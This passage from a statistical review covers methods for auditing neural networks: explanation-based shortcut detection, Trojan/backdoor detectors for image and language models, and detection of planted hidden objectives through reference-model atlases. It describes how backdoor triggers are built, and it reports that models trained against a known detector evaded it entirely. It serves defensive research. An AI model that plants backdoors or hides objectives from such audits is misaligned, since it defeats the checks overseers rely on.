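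However, the experiment used few models. With 12 references, a sound target has a 1 in 13 chance of ranking highest, so the false-alarm rate is about 8%. The experiment also had only one model for each strength of the shortcut. None of the five methods Denain and Steinhardt tested detected any of three models trained without images of one class, but a method that detects 63% of such models would still miss all three 5% of the time (own calculation).

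### What 200 people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge dog classifiers. The researchers told one group that the classifier might rely on spurious signals and did not tell the other. Participants saw heat maps from SmoothGrad, concept scores from TCAV, influential training images (those that most affected the model's answer), or only the model's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings, with an asterisk where the paper marks statistical significance.

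| Explanation | Not warned, normal model | Not warned, spurious model | Warned, normal model | Warned, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influential images | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The paper concludes that participants who had received no warning did not conclusively reject the spurious model with any of the explanations, and that those who had been warned did so only with concept scores. This conclusion depends on treating a median rating of 3, the middle of the scale, as a failure to reject. Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the spurious model's median rating from 4 to 3, and the paper marks all three results as significant, so the explanations did affect people's judgement of the model.

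An explanation helps an auditor detect a spurious model only if it lowers that model's rating more than a normal model's. Influential images lowered the median rating of both models by the same amount, so they may only have made people more cautious. Heat maps and concept scores look better, since without a warning they left the normal model's median rating at 4. But the analyses the paper describes compare explanations with each other or with the control group, one condition at a time, and do not test whether the drop was larger for spurious models than for normal ones.

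The study's power depends on the number of people in each of the 16 cells, which the paper does not report. Some participants rated more than one condition, so the cells could be larger than 200/16 = 12.5 people. The table below shows the smallest differences a study could detect with 80% power at a 5% significance level, assuming that ratings within a cell have a standard deviation of one point and that the cells are independent (own calculation).

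| People per cell | Difference between two cells | Difference between two drops in rating |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or 13 | 1.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 25 | 0.8 points | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |

With 12 or 13 people per cell, the study could have missed a full-point effect of an explanation. A non-significant result, such as the one for heat maps among warned participants who saw the spurious model, is therefore weak evidence that the explanation had no effect. Having the same people rate both kinds of model would make the comparison of drops in ratings more precise, because it would remove differences between generous and strict raters.

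*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a later set of user studies in which researchers recruited 240 people for each of three datasets, with 30 in each condition, to ensure sufficient power. Thirty people per condition is enough to detect a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations between two conditions (own calculation). The researchers also measured performance instead of opinion, by testing how well people could predict a classifier's answers after seeing explanations. However, adding participants, like adding audit inputs, does not show how people would judge other models with the same defect.

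### A classifier that reads explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argued that the similarity measures could not show whether explanations contain evidence of a shortcut. They created artificial heat maps to test this. One set was ideal, marking the shortcut in spurious models and the object in normal ones, and had a CCM of 0.991. Another set was random noise, yet its CCM was almost the same, at 0.996.

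These values also conflict with the scale that Adebayo's team used, which assumed that random images have an SSIM near zero. The formula for SSIM suggests a possible reason:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

Here μ is the mean brightness of an image, σ² its variance and σ_xy the covariance of the two images. The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero, and software sets them from the expected range of pixel values. If the values in a heat map are small compared with that range, the constants dominate, and any two maps score close to 1. Two studies can therefore get very different scores from similar heat maps if they scale the maps differently.

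Cardozo and colleagues replaced the similarity score with a second classifier, which predicts from an explanation whether the model behind it is spurious. In theory, a perfect classifier's loss equals 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of spurious models and those of non-spurious models. The divergence is 0 bits if the two sets have the same distribution and 1 bit if they never overlap. Real classifiers are imperfect, so the team used accuracy as the score, where guessing gives 0.5. Unlike SSIM, accuracy is comparable across heat maps, concepts and influential examples.

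For each type of shortcut, the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models from different starting weights. They trained the second classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. They used separate images for training the models, training the second classifier and testing it. The accuracy figures below are for dSprites, a dataset of simple flat shapes, with a small square as the shortcut.

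| Explanation | All images | Marked class, no square | Other classes, no square | Marked class, with square | Other classes, with square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 0.799 | 0.837 | 0.590 | 0.902 | 0.916 |
| Influential examples | 0.887 | 0.937 | 0.860 | 0.891 | 0.887 |
| Concepts | 0.715 | 0.645 | 0.578 | 0.827 | 0.831 |

The second classifier did well even where similarity was so high that there seemed to be nothing to find, as with influential examples, which had a CCM of 0.991. On 3dshapes, a dataset of rendered three-dimensional objects, heat maps for the square had a CCM of 0.828, but the classifier was right every time, including on images without the square. A difference can be too small to affect the average similarity much and still be consistent enough for a classifier to use. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious signal that a person could have used in 3dshapes heat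 maps from unmarked classes without the shortcut.

### What 60 held-out models can establish

The table gives accuracy per explanation, but the test set contains only 60 models. Explanations of the same model are not independent evidence, because they share that model's peculiarities. If an accident of training leads a normal model to put unusual weight on the left edge of every image, and the classifier has learned to associate this with the shortcut, that one accident will cause the classifier to misjudge hundreds of the model's heat maps.

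Suppose first that the classifier gives the same verdict on every explanation of a given model. The test is then equivalent to 60 guesses, and the classifier must get 37 right, or 62%, to beat chance at the 5% level. The test would have 80% power only if the classifier's true accuracy were at least about 66% (own calculation). The overall accuracies of 0.799 and 0.887 are well above the 62% threshold, but the 0.590 for heat maps of other classes without the square and the 0.578 for concepts are below it.

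In practice, verdicts on the same model will probably agree only in part. Statisticians who survey people in clusters, such as pupils within schools, use a formula for this situation:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Mm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

M is the number of models, m is the number of explanations per model, and ρ is the correlation between the classifier's errors on two explanations of the same model. The result is the number of independent explanations that would give an equally precise estimate. For 60 models, it grows as follows (own calculation, with the 95% margin of error for a classifier that guesses).

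| Explanations per model | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 | Margin of error | Effective number, ρ = 0.5 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | ±13 points | 60 | ±13 points |
| 10 | 316 | ±5.5 points | 109 | ±9.4 points |
| 100 | 550 | ±4.2 points | 119 | ±9.0 points |
| 1,000 | 595 | ±4.0 points | 120 | ±8.9 points |

The effective number of explanations cannot exceed M/ρ, however many the team draws. At a correlation ρ of 0.1, an accuracy of 0.590 is clearly better than chance. At 0.5, that accuracy is borderline, and an accuracy of 0.578 is within the margin of error. The paper gives 95% confidence intervals of at most ±0.04, based on five runs. If those runs used the same 200 models, the intervals omit the uncertainty from testing on only 60 of them.

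Some information about the shortcut probably reaches explanations of unrelated images, although no single low score proves it. Across both datasets and all three shortcuts, every kind of explanation scored above 0.55 on shortcut-free images from other classes. The three kinds of explanation come from the same models, so these 18 results amount to at most six independent ones. Six classifiers guessing at random would all score above 0.5 with a probability of 1 in 64, or about 0.016 (own calculation).

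An auditor of an unknown model also couldn't expect these accuracies, because the second classifier was trained on 70 models with exactly the defect it had to detect. Trojan detectors have the same advantage, since researchers train them on hundreds or thousands of models. An auditor who doesn't know the shortcut can't produce those 70 examples. The result shows that the explanations contain evidence of the defect, but not how to find it without labelled models.

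### Reliance on a shortcut or exposure to it

Later studies support the original finding that an auditor who lacks images with the shortcut may see nothing wrong. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch that a classifier learned to use to recognise sheep. A Grad-CAM heat map of a misclassified test image without the patch could not show the cause of the error. The researchers found the cause by tracing the prediction back to pixels in the training images, which an outside auditor may not have.

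Having many images doesn't help much if few of them reveal the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tested Spectral Relevance Analysis, which sorts large numbers of heat maps into clusters so that an auditor can spot the classifier's distinct strategies. They report that the method worked poorly when features were complex or when very few images broke the link between the shortcut and the label.

Comparing models trained in different ways can also locate a shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) does this by correlating the heat maps of three such models. The correlations were stable across several training seeds, although one of the three types was somewhat less so, so a summary of many heat maps can be steadier than the individual maps.

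*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) raises a different problem for all comparisons between spurious and normal models. If the normal models' training images contain no marks, the two groups differ both in whether they rely on the mark and in whether they were trained on images containing it. A second classifier could learn to recognise either difference.

To separate them, the team trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the confounded condition, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the label. In the balanced condition, it appeared on half of each, so it was equally common overall but didn't help to predict the label. The third condition had no watermarks. For each condition, the team trained five networks on each of five random splits of the data. The confounded networks did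 rely on the watermark. Their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on balanced test images, where the balanced networks scored 0.89.

The heat maps hardly reflected this. Clark and colleagues divided the average importance of pixels in the watermark area by the average across the whole image. With five heat-map methods, this ratio was around 2 if the test image had a watermark and around 1 if it did not, regardless of how the network had been trained. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the network came from the confounded or the balanced condition explained only 2 to 3%. The heat maps assigned the watermark more importance in networks trained without watermarks than in either of the other groups. An auditor who used those networks as references would have found the confounded networks less suspicious than the references.

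The difference between confounded and balanced networks was nevertheless highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶). The p-value is this small because the team averaged the scores of the five networks from a single split and treated the 1,440 test images as the observations. The test therefore shows that these particular networks differ on average over images, but it does not account for how much the result would change with newly trained networks. If the observations were the five networks per condition, the smallest p-value a one-sided rank test could give would be 1/252. Even with 25 independent networks per condition and no overlap between the two groups' scores, it would be about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ (own calculations).

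## Trojan detectors trained on hundreds or thousands of models

A Trojan, also called a backdoor, is a planted defect that appears only when the input contains a trigger. A traffic-sign classifier with a Trojan might read ordinary stop signs correctly but read a stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign. Running more ordinary inputs won't reveal the trigger, so researchers have increased the number of models instead. They train large collections of sound and Trojaned networks, as Cardozo and colleagues did with shortcuts, and then train a second classifier to tell the two kinds apart.

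*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a detector of this type called Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD). MNTD uses only a model's outputs, so it isn't an interpretability method, but it is still useful for planning an interpretability audit because its developers measured how detection depends on the number of reference models.

### How Meta Neural Trojan Detection works

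The auditor starts with a small set of clean data. In the main experiments this was 2% of the original training set, while the attacker had 50%. The auditor trains many reference models on the clean data. The sound ones differ only in their random starting weights. For each Trojaned one, the auditor draws a random trigger and a random target label, adds poisoned copies of some training examples, and gives those copies the target label. The trigger turns an input x into

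$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\big((1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha\,x\big)$$

Here m is a mask that equals 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, t is the trigger's pattern, and α is its transparency. A small mask with α = 0 gives an opaque patch, while a mask over the whole input with α near 0.9 blends in a faint pattern.

The auditor then runs ten query inputs, which begin as random noise, through every reference model. If the task has ten classes, each model returns 10 × 10 = 100 numbers. A small network, the meta-classifier, uses these numbers to estimate whether the model has a Trojan. Training adjusts the meta-classifier and the queries together:

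$$\min_{\theta,\,x_1,\dots,x_{10}}\ \sum_i L\big(C_\theta(f_i(x_1),\dots,f_i(x_{10})),\,b_i\big)$$

where f_i is a reference model, b_i records whether it has a Trojan, C_θ is the meta-classifier with weights θ, and L is a penalty for wrong answers. The auditor owns the reference models, so the gradient can pass back through them to each pixel of a query. Each training step changes the pixels in the direction that makes the two kinds of model easier to separate. The target only has to answer the ten finished queries.

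Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 sound and 2,048 Trojaned reference models. For handwritten digits, each model took about 12 seconds to train, so the full set took about 14 hours on one graphics card. They tested the detector on 256 sound target models and 256 for each type of attack. The table gives the AUROC by task for both this detector and a version trained only on sound reference models.

| Task | Patch | Blended pattern | Patch, sound references only | Blended pattern, sound references only |
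|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.616 | 0.5 or less |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.920 | 0.955 | 0.640 | 0.738 |
| Spoken commands | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.875 | 0.859 |
| Electricity use | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Film reviews | 0.892 | not applicable | 0.5 or less | not applicable |

Detectors with the lower values in the first two columns could miss many Trojaned models. If the scores of sound and Trojaned models follow normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 has a power of about 63% at a 5% false-alarm rate (own calculation).

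Detectors trained only on sound models worked for electricity use but did no better than guessing in two other cases. Xu and colleagues did not explain why. One possibility is that sound models differ from each other in many ways, and a detector trained without Trojan examples can't learn which differences indicate a Trojan.

### How many references the detectors needed

Xu and colleagues repeated the training for patches on digits and photographs, using fewer reference models. They report that 128 sound and 128 Trojaned models gave a good result, and that performance kept improving with more. At 12 seconds each, these 256 models take 51 minutes to train (own calculation).

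Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed (2024), in *TRIGS*, ran a similar test on a detector that uses a model's gradients. For each class, TRIGS starts from a random image and changes it step by step to maximise the model's score for that class, then does the same to minimise the score. The resulting images form the model's signature, and a second classifier learns to recognise the signatures of Trojaned models. For one Trojaned model whose trigger sat in the corners of images, the signature showed traces of the trigger in its corners.

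The team trained 500 sound and 500 Trojaned reference models, then used only 750, 500, 250 or 100 of them. Performance fell slightly with as few as 250 models, especially when the reference models were trained on at least 8% of the original data, but it fell more with 100. Both studies got good results with about 250 models in total, on small image classifiers.

MNTD and TRIGS use many more reference models than the 19 with which a rank test can reach p = 0.05. The rank test assumes the auditor has already chosen a score, such as the weight on an applicant's name, whereas these detectors have to learn from the references which score to compute.

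### Why ten inputs are enough

An auditor who samples inputs at random needs about 300 to be fairly sure of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100. MNTD needs only ten because it searches across thousands of models for inputs on which clean and Trojaned networks respond differently. These inputs don't need to contain the target's trigger, which the auditor doesn't know, because learning a trigger also changes a network's outputs on some other unusual inputs, and this change is similar across many Trojaned models.

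Every model receives the same ten queries, so the only remaining variation comes from differences between models. Xu and colleagues found that the number of queries had little effect on performance.

### What 256 sound targets can establish

If the auditor sets a threshold in advance and none of the 256 sound targets exceeds it, the formula for rare failures gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1.2% on the false-alarm rate.

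If 1% of models on the market had Trojans and the detector caught all of them, a false-alarm rate of 1.2% would make more than half of its alarms false. If a detector raised no false alarms on the 100 sound test models in one of the TRIGS datasets, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate would be 3.0%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 sound test models with no false alarms (own calculations). Training the detector on more reference models may improve it, but tightening the bound requires more sound models kept out of training.

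Setting the threshold in advance is hard. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) reran MNTD in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* and found that its published code used the median score of the test models as the threshold, which an auditor with a single target doesn't have. With the median of the training references as the threshold instead, accuracy was between 49.8% and 52.5%, about the same as guessing. In one case the median was −4.69 for the references and 15.70 for the test models. A shift like this doesn't change the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

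Differences in training probably caused the shift. The reference models were trained for 100 passes through 2% of the data, and the test models for four passes through 50%. When Qiu and colleagues then trained the Trojan-free photo classifiers for eight passes and left the Trojaned ones at four, the AUROC for patches fell from 0.96 to 0.50.

Qiu and colleagues also trained 20 sound and 20 Trojaned networks of another architecture, VGG11, until they converged. The AUROC was 0.43, which is within the range expected from guessing with so few models (own calculation). When the sound networks trained for twice as long as the Trojaned ones, the AUROC dropped to 0.13, meaning that the detector usually gave sound models higher suspicion scores than Trojaned ones. Qiu and colleagues concluded that the score tends to be higher for any well-trained model.

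Giving only the sound models extra training is a harsh test, but an auditor often doesn't know how long the developer trained the target. The bound of 1.2% therefore applies only to sound models trained in the same way as the 256. Closer matching is slow. Qiu and colleagues report that fully training one ResNet-50 takes about an hour, so training 256 would take almost 11 days on one machine (own calculation).

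### Trojans missing from the reference set

MNTD generalised better to unfamiliar Trojans than to unfamiliar training. The trigger patches in its image reference models covered at most 5 × 5 pixels. Xu and colleagues tested it on larger triggers, including an apple, a heart and a watermark, and the AUROC was 0.97 or higher for digits and 0.89 to 0.98 for photographs. The AUROC was at least 0.98 for Trojans that shift every label to the next class, although all the Trojaned reference models used a single target label. MNTD also detected Trojans from two attacks that don't poison the original training data, with AUROCs of 0.93 or higher.

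Unfamiliar architectures lowered the AUROC more. For a task with cats and dogs, the team trained reference models of five architectures and tested on a sixth, which gave AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.90. Each value comes from 16 sound and 16 Trojaned targets and has a margin of error of about 0.14 (own calculation), so the differences between architectures may be due to chance. In TRIGS, a change of architecture lowered the AUROC to between 0.8 and 0.9.

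An attacker who knows the detector can defeat it. Xu and colleagues added the meta-classifier's score to the attacker's training objective, and the resulting Trojaned models always evaded detection. As a defence, the researchers gave the meta-classifier secret random weights and tuned only the queries. Against attackers who built their own similar detector and trained their models to fool it, this version reached AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.97.

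### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop Trojan detectors. Teams submitted detectors to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tested them on models the teams had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a detector that reads a model's weights directly. It selects the weights that best separate sound from Trojaned reference models and combines them by logistic regression. The table compares the detector's standard version with the best other detector in six rounds.

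| Round and task | Training models | Architectures | AUROC, weights | AUROC, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 144 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image recognition | 288 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 121 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, learning to act in a simulated environment | 238 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 120 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, learning to act in a simulated environment | 222 | 2 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

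Round 15 had one model fewer than round 13, so the number of references doesn't explain the failure in round 13. Round 13 mixed several datasets and architectures, whereas round 10 had the same kind of task but used a single dataset. The detector that did well in round 13 relied on trigger inversion, which searches each target for an input pattern that changes its answers.

Whether the models share an origin also matters. If two hidden neurons swap places along with their connections, the network computes the same function with its weights in a different order. Separately trained networks therefore can't be compared weight by weight. Sorting the weights within each layer partly solves this problem, and it raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers trained from random weights. After sorting, 20 training models were enough for an AUROC above 0.95 on small networks that classify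 pictures of clothing. The weights of models fine-tuned from a common ancestor already line up, so sorting them only discards information. For one such group, it lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80.

TrojAI's organisers gradually released fewer training models, in some rounds only one sound and one Trojaned model. In one experiment, researchers used sparse autoencoders to compare a Trojaned question-answering model with a single sound one. They used texts with the trigger word "playfully", texts with the harmless word "talkative", and texts with neither, and expected the trigger to change which features were active in the Trojaned model. At several layers the active features overlapped less in that model than in the sound one, but the same happened when the researchers compared two sets of harmless texts. With only one sound model for reference, they could have mistaken an ordinary difference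 between two models for a trace of the Trojan if they had not used the harmless word as a control.

### Detectors for language models

NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, the dataset for one of TrojAI's language-model rounds, contains 2 training models and 12 test models, all based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The winning detector, BAIT, works without training on reference models. It appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues them all with the same text, as it would if the token began a response that an attacker had planted.

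BAIT achieved an AUROC of 1.00 in that round. If half of the 12 models were sound, random guessing would rank them perfectly once in 924 attempts on average. But even if BAIT raised no false alarms on the six sound models, its true false-alarm rate could still be 39% (own calculations). In a wider test on 125 language models, BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98.

The Trojans in the official test worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues ran four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models whose Trojans had fallen short of that rate. The detectors' results varied widely, and the worst performed close to chance. But in the earlier question-answering round, weaker Trojans lowered the typical detector's AUROC by less than 0.05.

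Learning from labelled references is still practical for LoRA adapters, which are small weight changes added to an existing language model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) summarised each adapter in 20 statistics and trained a logistic regression on sound and poisoned adapters. The regression classified every unseen test adapter correctly for three model families with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

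However, *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) points out that the sound models used to develop such detectors do ordinary tasks. To its authors' knowledge, none has a harmless rule that changes the output as narrowly as a backdoor does. For example, a company might train its model to add a legal notice whenever a customer mentions a certain product. Perfect accuracy on ordinary adapters doesn't show whether a detector would wrongly flag that model.

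*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method that needs no labelled reference models. It ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic of the fine-tuned weights. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 81% (own calculation). The method found the trigger in none of the 16 cases where the attacker had adapted the training to it.

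## A language model compared with four others

Nobody can train hundreds of large language models for a single audit, so an auditor who wants reference models must use the few comparable ones that developers have already released. These differ from the target in architecture, training data and developer. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) proposes a way to compare a target with four such models.

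Their method starts by running the same text through the four reference models and recording each model's activations 60% of the way through its layers. An encoder E turns the four sets of activations into a single list of active features, z, drawn from 65,536 possible features. A separate linear decoder for each model then reconstructs that model's activations from the list:

$$z = E(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4), \qquad \hat{h}_i = D_i z$$

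Here h_i stands for the activations of model i, and D_i is its decoder. Wu and Che call the trained dictionary an atlas. The auditor interprets its features once and can reuse them for every new target. To add a target, the auditor leaves the atlas unchanged and fits one new decoder, D_*. The difference between the target's real activations and their reconstruction is the residual:

$$r_* = h_* - D_* z$$

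The auditor trains a second sparse dictionary on this residual. A mechanism that only the target has should appear there, because the atlas learned its features from the other models.

Wu and Che used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo. They trained one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, and audited the model left out of each.

### Six models with planted objectives

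The researchers fine-tuned each target to pursue one of three objectives, which were promoting the fictional dessert brand Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's theory of planetary motion, or slipping in praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The six resulting models expressed their objectives on all the audit prompts and none of the control prompts. For each model, the researchers trained a residual dictionary of 4,096 features on its answers, then ranked the features by how much more active each was in the audit answers than in the control answers.

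The planted objective ranked first in all six paired runs (three training seeds for each of the two targets, averaged over the objectives). Wu and Che also tried an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder on Mistral. A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on two models at once, in this case the target and Llama. The activation ratio in the table is a feature's average activation on audit answers divided by its average on control answers.

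| Method | Training data per target | Mean rank of planted objective | Activation ratios of top six features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas and residual dictionary | 52,622 tokens and 360 transcripts | 1 ± 0 | 5.2 to 21.8 (median 8.5) |
| SAE | 400 million tokens | 12 ± 6 | 4.9 to 18.8 (median 9.7) |
| Crosscoder | 400 million tokens | 9 ± 5 | 7.9 to 23.9 (median 10.7) |

The SAE and the crosscoder failed only in not ranking the objective first. Their top features separated the two kinds of answer about as well as the atlas's did, and an auditor who read the first 20 or 30 features would probably have found the objective with any of the three methods. The atlas's main advantages were a shorter list to read and much less training per target. The difference in rank is based on only three runs per baseline, all on the same three modified versions of Mistral. If three runs of one method all beat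 three runs of another, a one-sided rank test gives p = 1/20. Finding the objective in six models out of six is compatible with a true success rate as low as 61% (own calculations).

The experiment doesn't measure a false-alarm rate. Some feature always ranks first, so an auditor needs to know which feature ranks first in a sound model given the same prompts. The auditor in this test also had prompts that brought out the objective every time, and could have discovered the objective by reading the answers. Auditing games, in which teams must find an objective without such prompts, are a harder test.

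Wu and Che also checked whether the top features caused the behaviour, by suppressing the top six while the models wrote their answers. As they increased the intervention's strength from 14 to 15 to 16, the share of answers that expressed the objective fell from 59% to 5% to zero. The share for control prompts was zero both before and during the intervention, so this control couldn't reveal damage to ordinary answers. They acknowledge that such interventions can make answers generic, and treat the result as a diagnostic.

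### Whether Qwen is an outlier

The second finding concerns the original Qwen, with nothing planted in it. Wu and Che replaced its activations with the atlas's reconstruction and measured the shift in its predictions using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The shift was 1.25, about seven times as large as when Qwen was one of the reference models and six times the average for the reference models. They report that both differences exceed 15 standard deviations.

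That standard deviation comes from three training runs of the atlas, with the same language models each time. It measures how much the result would change if someone retrained the atlas, but not how much one ordinary language model differs from another. A trained dictionary adds a third source of spread to the two that every audit has:

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \sigma_{\text{model}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{dictionary}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{input}}^2}{n}$$

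Here m is the number of dictionaries and n is the number of inputs. Retraining the atlas reduces only the middle term. Three runs also give a poor estimate of that term. The true standard deviation could be as much as 6.3 times the estimate, which would shrink a gap of 15 standard deviations to 2.4 (own calculation, 95% limit for normally distributed results).

With four reference models, as with Chen and colleagues' four reruns, a rank test cannot give a p-value below 0.2. Reaching 0.2 would also require treating all five models alike, but the atlas learned to reconstruct the four reference models and not the target, which puts any target at a disadvantage. A fairer test would leave out each of the five models in turn and compare the results. Wu and Che did this for two models, one of them Mistral, which had a shift of 0.43. With Mistral as the only comparable reference, the smallest possible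 p-value is 0.5.

Their results for Mistral and Qwen inside and outside the atlas show how much each model lost by being left out.

| Measure | Mistral, included | Mistral, left out | Qwen, included | Qwen, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance the atlas can't explain | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Increase in prediction loss (nats) | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 1.04 |

Leaving a model out raised the unexplained variance by 0.24 for Mistral and 0.20 for Qwen, so Qwen was not unusual on this measure. But it raised the prediction loss by 0.19 for Mistral and 0.99 for Qwen (own calculations), possibly because Qwen has a few dimensions with extremely large activations, which the atlas reconstructs poorly. Errors in those dimensions could disrupt Qwen's predictions even if Qwen has no behaviour that the other models lack.

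To find what the atlas had missed, Wu and Che compared 96 political transcripts with 96 neutral ones. The most distinctive residual features in Qwen concerned emergency powers, media suspensions during unrest, and law-and-order arguments. Suppressing these features lowered Qwen's refusal rate on political prompts from 100% to 64%, and the share of answers with a law-and-order framing from 100% to 42%. Answers to 100 prompts about topics such as mathematics and recipes hardly changed.

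This is good evidence that the features affect Qwen's political answers. It's weaker evidence that Qwen is unusual, because ranking features by comparing political with neutral transcripts tends to put political ones first in any model. Mistral's residual dictionary also contained political features, including some about denying protest permits. The percentages for Qwen come from 20 prompts per measure, with 50 answers each. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, those 1,000 answers give about as much information as 39 independent ones (own calculation).

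Wu and Che call the Qwen finding uncontrolled and relative to the panel of reference models, not a claim about Qwen in itself. Western developers trained all four reference models, and the political features might have been part of the atlas if it had included models more closely related to Qwen. Wu and Che also warn that the method treats any mechanism shared by all the reference models as normal, so it can't detect a defect that all of them have.

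The atlas also leaves 31 to 53% of the variance unexplained in its own reference models. A feature in the target's residual may therefore exist in the reference models too, in the part of their activations that the atlas does not capture. Training residual dictionaries for the reference models would test this.

### How much dictionaries change with the seed

The dictionary term in the variance formula can be large. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. They matched features between the two SAEs and counted a match as shared if the features' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. The 30% overlap that Chen and colleagues cite comes from SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

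If two SAEs of that size were trained separately on two identical models, about 92,000 features in each would therefore have no counterpart in the other (own calculation). An auditor who took these for differences between the models would be wrong about every one. The auditor wouldn't discover the mistake by reading the features, because many unshared features have clear meanings. One represented abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of just 0.10.

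Smaller dictionaries are more stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports on SAEs with 15 features, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares three larger sizes.

| Source | Features in dictionary | Share matched across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 | 93.3% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 91.8% |
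| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

The studies used different models and training methods, so size isn't the only reason for the differences. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found matches for only 1.1 to 3.9% of features when it required the two features in a pair to be each other's nearest neighbours. This strict rule may not explain the low percentages, because *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) got nearly the same matches with two different rules. Training time could be a factor, since Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap.

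Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, and a feature reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time on average. Most features recurred in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The unstable ones were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and removing them did little harm to the SAE's reconstruction or the model's predictions. An auditor could reduce false alarms by ignoring unstable features, but might then miss a defect that is rarely active. Comparing groups of features may be safer, because the unstable features of different SAEs together covered much the same region of activation space.

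More inputs can't remove the variation between seeds. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) estimated a difference between topics from five SAEs trained on a very small language model. The standard error was 0.0018 from the choice of documents and 0.0038 from the choice of seeds. An interval that accounted only for documents ran from 0.023 to 0.030, while one that accounted for seeds ran from 0.016 to 0.037.

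### Features that appear to belong to one model

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem because both models share its features. Each feature j has one decoder vector per model, and the lengths of the two vectors indicate which model uses it. For a base model and a version fine-tuned for chat, researchers calculate

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\ \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

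A value of 0.5 means the vectors are equally long, and 1 means the feature has no vector in the base model. A value near 1 does not necessarily mean that chat training created the feature.

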